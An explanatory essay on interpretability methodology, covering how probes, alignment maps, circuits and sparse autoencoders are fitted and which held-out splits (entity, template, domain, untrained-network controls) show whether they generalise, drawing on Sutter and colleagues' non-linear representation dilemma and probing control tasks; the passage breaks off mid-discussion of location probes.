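# What held-out data an interpretability explanation must generalise to before it counts

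## What is an interpretability explanation fitted to, and what does holding data out mean?

A neural network computes its output through a long series of numerical steps, and training leaves no readable account of what those steps do. Interpretability research tries to supply one. Most of its explanations contain a part that researchers fit to data. They run the network on a set of inputs, record its internal activity, and keep the classifier, subspace, circuit or dictionary that works best on those inputs. An *explaining map* is anything they fit or select this way to translate the network's internals into the terms of an explanation.

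A map that explains a network can fit the inputs used to produce it and still fail to capture how the network works. Researchers therefore check the map on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. The value of this check depends on how much, and in what ways, the held-out examples differ from those used for fitting.

### Activations and a running example

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this process as a recursion in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where the activation at layer 0 is the input, each later activation is a function of the one before it, and the last layer gives the output. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, each vector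 holds 4,096 numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning by itself.

Much of the work on explaining maps uses one small task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) built such sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. It studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, which preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. An explanation has to show whether the network does something like this.

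### Four families of explaining map

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the trained network over a labelled dataset, stores the activations and trains the classifier to predict the label. For IOI, the label might be whether a name is usually a woman's or a man's. Only the probe's weights are fitted, while the network stays fixed. The score is the probe's accuracy on labelled activations it wasn't trained on. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the network. High accuracy shows that a classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

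An *interchange intervention* tests whether a model uses the information in part of an activation. The researcher replaces that part with the value it takes on another input and checks whether the output changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Paris is in the continent of". If copying in part of the activation from "Tokyo is a large city" changes the answer from Europe to Asia, that is evidence that this part carries the continent. If the model still answers "French" to a prompt about the language of Paris after the same swap, the part carries the continent separately from the language.

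Such a part rarely matches a set of the activation's coordinates, so researchers learn where it lies. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that identifies which part of an activation stands for which variable of a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns an alignment map, usually a rotation. DAS rotates the activations of a base input and a source input, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network.

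Their toy case shows why the rotation matters. A tiny network computes the logical AND of two inputs, and its middle layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. On the input (0, 1), the middle values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the network outputs "true" only if their sum exceeds 1.8. If the first middle value represented the first input, then replacing it with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should change the output to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the middle layer back by 20 degrees, swapping the first value, and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network correctly outputs "true".

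DAS finds its rotation by gradient descent. The training data are pairs of inputs, each with the output that the proposed algorithm predicts after the swap. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the proposed algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps on which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tried)

Researchers usually fit the alignment map on one set of interventions and compute IIA on new ones, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) does.

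A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a task. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small step by step backwards from the output and arrived at 26 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Researchers now automate most of this work, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the common method in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. It scores how much each connection matters to the output on each example, averages those scores over the dataset, and keeps the top-ranked connections until the circuit recovers a target share of the behaviour, generally 80% or more. This need not involve training new weights, but the circuit can still overfit its examples because they determine which connections are kept.

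To test a circuit, researchers *ablate* everything outside it: they replace those components' activations with an uninformative value, such as an average over many prompts or the value from a prompt with other names. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the full network's behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here C is the circuit, G is the full network, "empty" is the network with every component ablated, and m is a measure of performance. Usually m is the difference between the scores the network gives to the right answer and to a wrong one. If this difference is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 2/3. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit performs the same as the full network and 0 when it performs the same as the empty circuit, but it can also go above 1 or below 0.

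A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many. Training minimises both the error in rebuilding the activation and the total size of the feature values, and minimising the size pushes most values to zero. For one SAE on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues turned vectors of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. SAE training uses no labels, so researchers need a second fit to find out what a feature stands for. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features and kept those with large enough weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead takes the 20 features that share the most information with the labels on the training split. A claim about an SAE feature therefore rests on at least two datasets, and a test sentence held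 out from one can appear in the other. Often a language model also writes a description of the feature from texts that activate it, and those texts are a third dataset.

In all four families the score is an average over a sample, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this to put them into one statistical scheme. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, used to answer some range of questions about it. The error that matters is the average over the whole range, but a researcher can minimise it only on a finite sample of questions and inputs. Probe accuracy, IIA and faithfulness are special cases of this scheme. The researcher must declare the range of questions as part of the claim. This requirement is useful because these methods can return plausible explanations even for untrained networks, much as the brain-scanning study behind the paper's title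 found responses to human emotion in a dead fish.

### The grid of entities, templates and domains

Test prompts for explaining maps mostly come from filling templates with entities, so they form a grid with entities as rows, templates as columns and a prompt in each cell. For example, the name "Mary" is a row and the sentence about the store is a column. A change of *domain*, meaning another dataset, topic, language or format, gives a separate grid. Rai and colleagues make one such change by using single letters in place of names.

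There are four simple ways to hold out prompts. A *random split* holds out scattered cells. An *entity split* holds out whole rows, so the test names never occur in training. A *template split* holds out whole columns (RAVEL calls this the Context split), and a *domain split* holds out a whole grid. A split can also hold out rows and columns at once, as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does for IOI.

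Suppose a probe is trained to classify, from an activation, whether the name in a prompt is usually a woman's. Putting each of 100 names, half of them women's, into each of 20 templates gives 2,000 prompts. A random 80/20 split puts 1,600 in the training set and 400 in the test set. A given name would be absent from training only if all 20 of its prompts were in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2^20, or 1 in 10^14.

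A lookup table could replace the probe. It stores one label for each name in the training data and guesses for any other name. Under the random split it scores 100%, because every name appears in the training data. It also scores 100% when four templates are held out, because every name also occurs in the other 16. When 20 names are held out, the table has no entry for any test prompt, and its score falls to 50%, which is chance. All three test sets contain 400 prompts that were not in the training data, but only the one with held-out names shows that the table has just memorised a label for each name.

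The result would reverse for a different property. If the label is whether the indirect object comes first or second in the sentence, and each template fixes that order, a table keyed on the template will pass tests on any number of new names but fail on new templates. A random split catches only a table keyed on the exact prompt.

| Split | What it hides | Table keyed on the name | Table keyed on the template | Table keyed on the whole prompt |
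|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | scattered cells | 100% | 100% | chance |
| Entity | rows | chance | 100% | chance |
| Template | columns | 100% | chance | chance |
| Domain | a whole grid | 100% if the names recur, otherwise chance | 100% if the templates recur, otherwise chance | chance |

So a split exposes memorisation only if the keys under which answers could be stored do not recur in the held-out data. Even a domain split, which sounds the most severe of the four, will not expose a table keyed on names if the new dataset contains the same names.

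A real probe receives a vector and has to identify the word from it before it can look anything up, which turns out to be easy. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, studied networks that translate from French, and gave a meaningless yes/no label to a random half of the vocabulary. With the same words in training and test, a linear classifier predicted the label from the network's word vectors with 86% accuracy, and a non-linear one with 98%. Because the label was random, the classifiers could predict it only by identifying each word. Bisazza and Tump then split the vocabulary, so that no test word occurred in training, and probed for tense, number and gender. The probes now did no better on the word vectors than always guessing the most common class. They still clearly beat that baseline on a later layer, whose activations also reflect the surrounding sentence.

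How much a probe memorises individual words depends on the set-up. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) trains probes to predict parts of speech from a Czech–English translation network, and compares their accuracy on words that did and did not occur in training. A linear probe trained on word vectors from 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences and contextual activations, the figures were 95.8% and 95.9%. A random split would have been harmless in the second case, but the comparison was needed to show that.

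Removing a key cleanly is harder than the grid suggests. In running text, common words occur in nearly every sample of sentences, so researchers can hold out mostly rare ones. Inputs with two entities are also difficult to split. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, worked with word pairs such as "cat" and "animal", where a classifier can learn that "animal" in the second slot usually means "yes". To prevent this, they divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, and had to discard every pair that mixed the two, about half of each dataset. An IOI prompt also contains two names, so splitting by entity means discarding prompts in the same way unless the researcher generates new ones.

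*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) reports that when the validation set shares words with the training set, tuning picks settings that encourage memorisation and do worse on new words. Even when the data are split by entity, the held-out entities can share features with the training ones. If most of the women's names in the sample end in "a", a table that predicts gender from the last letter will do well on names outside the sample.

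### Inputs, interventions and tasks

The grid describes inputs, which are all a researcher can hold out when testing a probe. Subspaces and circuits also depend on what the researcher does to the network, so the *interventions* can be new as well. Using the same kind of swap on new pairs of prompts is a mild test, and using a new kind of swap is a stronger one. Mueller and colleagues supply eight kinds of altered prompt to swap from for every IOI prompt, including one that replaces the second mention of the subject with an unrelated third name.

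Their results on circuits show that the kind of intervention can matter a good deal. They tested IOI circuits by ablating with activations from altered prompts, and measured the gap between faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. On GPT-2 small, one standard method left a gap of 0.03 when it had selected the circuit using that same kind of ablation, and 0.29 when it had selected the circuit by ablating with average activations. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B the gaps were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. Joshi and colleagues would accordingly limit a claim to the conditions the researcher tested. If changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests under those conditions, they would not extend the claim to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

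*Tasks* can be new too, but whether an explanation should generalise to them depends on what it claims. Rai and colleagues selected a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The low score on the box task supports the claim that the circuit is specific to addition. A circuit described as general machinery for looking things up in a prompt would have to score well on both the box task and the task it was selected on.

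## Why is a random held-out split not enough?

A random split fails to expose a lookup table keyed on names. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that a flexible enough alignment map can change a network's output in the right way by memorising, which looks much harder than memorising labels. They proved that a map that makes the right changes exists for almost any network and algorithm. They also trained maps that scored 100% on language models with random weights, using a split that kept sentences apart but let names recur. When the test set used new names, they could no longer find a working map for the random network, but they still found one for the trained network.

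### The theorem and its assumptions

An algorithm here is a set of variables computed in a fixed order from input to output. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with a single inner variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to"). The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Suppose the base prompt is the ABBA example, where the right answer is "Juana", and the source is an ABAB prompt. Copying the variable from source to base should change the answer to "Kristi".

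Geiger and colleagues searched for alignment maps among rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind their method, requires only that the map be invertible within each layer. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, under five assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, and gives an IIA of 100%.

1. *Countable inputs.* One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
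2. *Input-injective layers.* Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with random weights has this property with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
3. *Output-surjective layers.* At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network output that answer. The activation need not come from any real input. A language model can break this assumption in theory, because its last layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.
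4. *Matchable orderings.* The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. *A network that solves the task.* Without any intervention, the network gives the right answer on every input.

The first four assumptions are mild for a modern language model. The fifth excludes untrained networks and networks that fail the task, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments on those networks.

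### How a free map can fit any algorithm

The proof relies on how irregular an invertible function can be. Take one layer and an algorithm with one variable, and let h_i be the activation that input i produces. By the second assumption, all the h_i are different. Now choose a map φ that gives each of them a code of two numbers,

φ(h_i) = (a_i, b_i),

so that no two inputs share an a and no two share a b. There are more than enough real numbers for this, because the inputs are countable. The first number stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second sits in the spare neuron. An interchange intervention with base i and source j copies the first number across, which gives the code (a_j, b_i).

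This code identifies both inputs, so it also determines the output that the algorithm predicts for the swap. If i and j are different, no input has this code, so Sutter and colleagues can choose which activation the inverse map sends it to. They pick one that makes the rest of the network output the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Since a network's output changes continuously, a small region around that activation gives the same answer. The region contains uncountably many points and there are only countably many swaps, so each swap can have its own activation and the map stays invertible. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats this step layer by layer.

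The resulting map is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. For 1,000 prompts, it stores the right answer to each of the 999,000 swaps between different prompts. It requires only that the network have activations that identify the input and other activations that lead to each answer, so the algorithm's variable need not exist anywhere in the network.

If inputs i and j are the same, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its original answer. For this case, the proof needs a network that solves the task. But nearly all the swaps that IIA counts are between different inputs, so a map could score well even on a network that gets the task wrong.

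### Small networks

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, and a greedy search picks the neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is as powerful as the rotation in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. Adding layers or width to a RevNet makes it more flexible.

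Their first task came from Geiger and colleagues. The input consists of four vectors of four numbers each, and the network must report whether

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

holds, meaning that the two pairs are either both equal or both unequal. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this with over 99% accuracy. The main candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones, where guessing gives about 50%.

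The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With the linear map, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, consistent with earlier results from Geiger and colleagues. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers, so there was no longer a drop that a researcher could take as evidence of where the network keeps the equalities. On networks with random weights, the most flexible RevNet still reached over 80% IIA at the first layer in the best of five runs.

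Memorised entities can't explain that 80%. The vectors are drawn at random from a continuous range, so a test vector practically never occurs in training, and the random split is effectively an entity split already. Sutter and colleagues leave open why their maps generalise to new data, but it seems more likely that the RevNet compared the vectors itself. The network's first layer is a linear transformation of 16 inputs into 16 values, which normally preserves the whole input even when the weights are random, so a flexible map can compute the equalities from it. If this explanation is right, testing on new entities can detect a map that has memorised the old ones, but not one that has learned to do the task.

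Sutter and colleagues also tested a candidate algorithm whose only inner variable is a copy of x1. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map here too. With the full training set, the RevNet never got above 55%, even on the interventions used to train it. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those. The RevNet could apparently memorise a thousand arbitrary entries but not a million, and they conclude that it lacked the capacity for the very complicated function in the proof.

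### Language models that cannot do the task

For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used four models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a suite of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two larger models learn the task. At the middle layer, they swapped half of the coordinates that the map produced. They trained each map with two passes over a million interventions. The possible answers were the two names in the prompt, so guessing is again right about 50% of the time.

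With a RevNet as the map, IIA was perfect on all four models when their weights were still random. None of them could do IOI at that point, yet by the usual standard each implemented the algorithm. The trained 31M and 70M models, which also fail the task, could be aligned too, though less accurately than the untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training and that their activations then concentrate in a few directions, which would make inputs harder for the map to separate. Even so, if IIA measures how well a model implements an algorithm for a language task, it is odd that it falls as the model learns about language.

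The checkpoints of the 410M model show how much the result depends on the map. The model starts to do IOI at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000, and RevNets of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. The linear map came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. So IIA under the eight-layer map did not distinguish a model that does the task from one that doesn't, whereas IIA under the linear map roughly did.

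All of these scores came from held-out data. Sutter and colleagues made sure that no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, which most researchers would consider a proper split. A map that relied on recognising whole prompts would have failed on the test set. But the same names appeared in both sets, so a map could still succeed by learning how this random network represents each name.

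### The test with new names

In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment with completely different sets of names for training and evaluation. They used the 410M model at layer 12, with a linear map and with RevNets of 8 and 16 layers. The paper describes the outcome in words and a plot, without printed scores:

| Pythia-410m | Test set | RevNet map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
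| Untrained | new sentences, names may recur | perfect | well short of perfect |
| Untrained | new names | no alignment found | no alignment found |
| Fully trained | new sentences, names may recur | perfect | close to perfect |
| Fully trained | new names | perfect | reasonably high |

When the held-out data used new names, the kind of map that had fitted the untrained model perfectly no longer worked on it. Sutter and colleagues infer that the earlier score on the untrained model may have depended critically on names that occurred in both sets. The RevNet's score on the trained model did not drop. The paper's main text reports that the map "fails to generalise" to new names, but doesn't mention that this happened only on the untrained model. The appendix result is more useful than a general failure would be, because changing the names in the held-out data distinguished a network that can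 do the task from one that can't.

Training may explain the difference. In an untrained model, each name has a random vector, and the vectors for "Juana" and "Kristi" have nothing in common that the vector for a new name would share, so what a map learns about some names helps little with others. Training gives names shared features, because they occur in similar sentences, and gives the larger models some way to determine who received the mango. Either could help a map work on new names.

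So it is unclear what the trained model's success is evidence for. The model may compute the order of the names and store it where the map finds it, as the explanation claims. Or it may only mark certain tokens as names and track which is which, while the RevNet does the comparison, as it seems to have done with the random vectors. The linear map's "reasonably high" score supports the first possibility, because a linear map can't compute much. But the score isn't conclusive, since it was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

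The test also covers only one task, one proposed algorithm, one model size and one layer, and it compares only the start and end of training. The appendix reports no test with new names on the trained 31M and 70M models. Testing them would be very informative, because they have learned what names have in common but still can't do IOI. If a RevNet passed the test on them, passing wouldn't show that a model uses the algorithm. The 410M model at step 1,000 would serve the same purpose.

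A search for a map can also fail because of how the map was trained. Sutter and colleagues repeated the main experiment on five further versions of the 410M model, trained from different random starting points. One version never learned IOI. Another learned it, but even a complex map failed to align with it, which the researchers attributed to training settings they lacked the resources to tune. Maps could also score poorly for a long time and then improve suddenly. On the untrained 31M model, for example, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped. So "no alignment found" is weaker evidence than a measured low score from a map that had clearly finished training. Here the same kind of map had succeeded on the same untrained model when names recurred, which makes bad luck in training a less likely explanation.

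### Why the theorem survives

The result with new names doesn't contradict the theorem. By Theorem 1, a perfect map exists for all inputs, including prompts with names held out of training. Writing that map down requires knowing the activation for every input and the network's response to every activation. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". A researcher who trains a map has only a sample of interventions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a sample will find a map that works outside it.

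Under the theorem's assumptions, some map always links the algorithm to the network, so a held-out test can't rule one out, and we learn nothing about how the network works from knowing that one exists. The test can show whether a given training procedure, using a given sample, finds a map that works on data of another kind. This claim is narrower than "the network implements the algorithm", and it depends on the procedure and the sample as well as the network, but it can turn out to be false.

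Passing a held-out test also doesn't guarantee that an explanation holds on untested inputs. A commenter in the forum thread *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that if an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model on inputs 1 to n, one can define a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on input n+1, where the abstraction fails. Testing the first n inputs can't distinguish the two models, however large n is. The commenter finds this unsurprising and concludes that researchers need assumptions to rule such models out, and should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

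### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. The theorem needs a wildly irregular function, so it doesn't apply if the map has to be linear. The main evidence for this remedy comes from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task on six vectors where the right answer is

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6).

One can compute this by working out the two brackets and joining them with "or", or by working out whether x3 = x4 and whether either of the other two pairs is equal, then joining those results with "and". The two methods always give the same output but use different inner variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second, then tested both algorithms on both networks.

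At the second layer, where the networks had been trained to encode the variables, linear maps identified the correct algorithm. On the network trained to use the first algorithm, IIA was perfect for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. On the network trained to use the second, it was perfect for the second and about 65% for the first. With a RevNet these differences vanished almost completely, and on the second network both algorithms scored 100%. The test inputs were new random vectors here too, so testing on new entities did not help distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one when the map was a RevNet.

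This is good evidence that a flexible map can hide a difference that a linear map reveals. It is weaker evidence that linear maps will find the right algorithm in an ordinary network, because Sutter and colleagues had trained these networks to keep each variable in a fixed set of neurons, which guarantees that a linear map can find it.

In other networks, linearity is an assumption about how the network stores information, and it can be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix, though they also cite the reply that "linear" features may span several dimensions, so a circle in a plane need not be a counterexample. The forum post *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring* describes a clearer case from a purpose-built puzzle. A small network predicts eight yes/no features, and at one layer a linear classifier can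 recover seven of them. The layer encodes the eighth, "country", only in combination with "food", as whether exactly one of the two is true. A linear classifier does no better than chance on "country". With DAS, the solvers found a single non-linear coordinate whose value they could swap to flip the network's output. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have concluded that the layer doesn't contain "country".

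A softer version of this remedy allows any map but penalises complexity. In the Pythia checkpoints, the complexity needed for perfect IIA fell as the model learned the task, which suggests that complexity is informative. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy an extra RevNet layer must add to justify its complexity. Researchers working on probes faced the same question earlier and proposed several answers, such as control tasks with random labels and measures of description length, but did not agree on one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the trade-off for alignment maps either. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with complexity.

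*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a training loss that restricts another part of the procedure by keeping swapped activations closer to natural ones. In the proof, every swap between different inputs produces an activation that no input produces by itself. Closeness alone doesn't block the construction, because activations extremely close to a real input's activation normally lead the network to the same answer, and the proof can use those. Such a loss may still make the irregular maps harder for training to find.

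*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a NeurIPS 2025 presentation, responds to Sutter and colleagues by proposing to restrict the algorithm to variables from established linguistic rules, such as vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word have to match. This would give researchers fewer and better hypotheses to test. But the theorem applies to well-motivated algorithms as well as arbitrary ones, so researchers using an unrestricted map would confirm a linguistic rule whether or not the network follows it. In a more general 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference specifies which mappings from activations to high-level structures are valid, and what data or assumptions a researcher needs to establish one. On that view, linearity is one such assumption, and researchers who rely on it should state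 it as part of their claim.

### Hardening the split and adding an untrained control

The other remedy leaves the form of the map unrestricted and makes the held-out data harder, which has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how networks store information. The RevNet passed the test with new names on the trained 410M model, so this test could have detected the order of the names even if that model had stored it in a non-linear form that a linear map would miss.

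A harder split requires the researcher to know what the map could have memorised. Sutter and colleagues held out names because they are the obvious thing to memorise in IOI, but their map might also have relied on the sentence patterns, which they didn't hold out. A harder split also works only if the network handles the new inputs in the same way as the old ones. And it is little help against a map that computes the variable itself, as the experiments with random vectors show. The researcher has to restrict the map to deal with that problem, so neither remedy can replace the other.

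The untrained network helps to tell which failure has occurred. A researcher takes the same architecture with random weights, trains the same kind of map on the same interventions, and scores it on the same held-out data. Random weights don't implement an algorithm for IOI, so any score above chance must come from the map, the data and the information about the input that passes through any network. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Geiger and colleagues, had found above-chance scores on random networks. They show how large the effect becomes with flexible maps. When names could recur, the RevNet scored 100% on both the trained and the untrained 410M model, so its score on the trained model was no evidence about what the model had learned. With new names, only the trained model kept its score, which shows that training contributed something.

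The control has to use the same split as the main experiment. If a researcher tested the trained network on new names and the untrained one on old names, both would score 100%, and the trained network's result would wrongly look worthless. Swapping the two sets of names would make a map that only memorises look like a real finding.

An untrained network is still a fairly weak control, because it lacks both the algorithm and everything else that training provides, including any common representation of names. A trained network that fails the task is a stricter control, and a network known to solve the task by another algorithm is stricter still. Sutter and colleagues used both kinds, but not with the split by names, and the RevNet aligned the algorithm with both the failing Pythia models and the networks that used the rival algorithm.

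## What should a probe generalise to?

Researchers who train probes ran into the problem of the untrained network years before Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, a type of recurrent network common in language processing before transformers. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech and its "supertag", a more detailed label for how the word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the best of the trained LSTMs beat one with random weights by only 3 percentage points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags.

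An untrained LSTM has learned nothing about grammar, but its activations still depend on the current word and the words around it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a part-of-speech probe identified those words and memorised the tags that went with them. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, its accuracy on the untrained LSTM's first layer fell from about 94% to about 75%, below the 82% achieved by giving each word its most common tag. On the best trained LSTM, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. They also trained probes to name a neighbouring word from an activation, and these were more accurate on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. The trained LSTMs' advantage on tags therefore couldn't come from word identity alone.

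### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise. Their *control task* keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but gives each word type (each distinct word) a random label. For parts of speech, they drew one of 45 tags for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. As with Bisazza and Tump's random labels, a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They then defined

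selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not improve selectivity, which was 4.1 with it and 4.5 without it. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it.

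A probe can do well on a control task only if the test words also occur in training. The tags are independent random draws, so the tags of known words carry no information about the tag of a new one. If a share s of the test tokens are words seen in training, and guessing is right with probability c, the best possible control accuracy is

s + (1 − s) × c

When ordinary text is split by sentence, s is close to 1. Under an entity split, s is 0, so every probe falls to chance on the control task and control accuracy no longer distinguishes between probes. The control task therefore measures the kind of memorisation that would not help a probe under an entity split.

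However, it measures how much a probe *could* memorise, whereas an entity split shows how much the probe's score depended on memorising. A probe with low selectivity may still have learned the real rule, since one rule that covers thousands of words is often easier to learn than thousands of separate entries. The Czech–English probes with 30,000 training sentences, for instance, were as accurate on unseen words as on seen ones. Low selectivity is a reason to run the entity split, but it can't be used to predict the result.

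Critics also doubt that the two accuracies are comparable. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses on new words, which is not true of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing for the representation to encode. This objection seems right to me for word identity, because an activation that identifies a word also determines that word's random label. Control accuracy therefore depends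 on the network as well as the probe.

Researchers can also use control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. *AUC* is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

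Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, trains a probe on the blocks sent so far, and uses it to encode the next one:

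L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns. The code is short if the probe can learn a rule from a few examples, and long if it has to learn a table with an entry for each word. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the control task was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, and ranking them by code length never did. Each new block is a small held-out test, but the blocks come from one corpus and share most of their words, so a short code is not evidence that the probe works on new words or in a new domain.

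### Holding out regions

For some properties, testing a probe on new names isn't enough. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of each name. On a random split of about 40,000 places worldwide, the probe for the 70B model reached an R² of 0.911, explaining about 91% of the variation in location. Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to remove duplicates, so this split was already close to an entity split.

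Gurnee and Tegmark describe how such a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model stores only a yes/no feature for each country, indicating whether a place is in it. The probe could multiply the feature for France by France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. This would put every French town, including those missing from the training data, at the centre of France. The probe would have learned where each country is from its labels.

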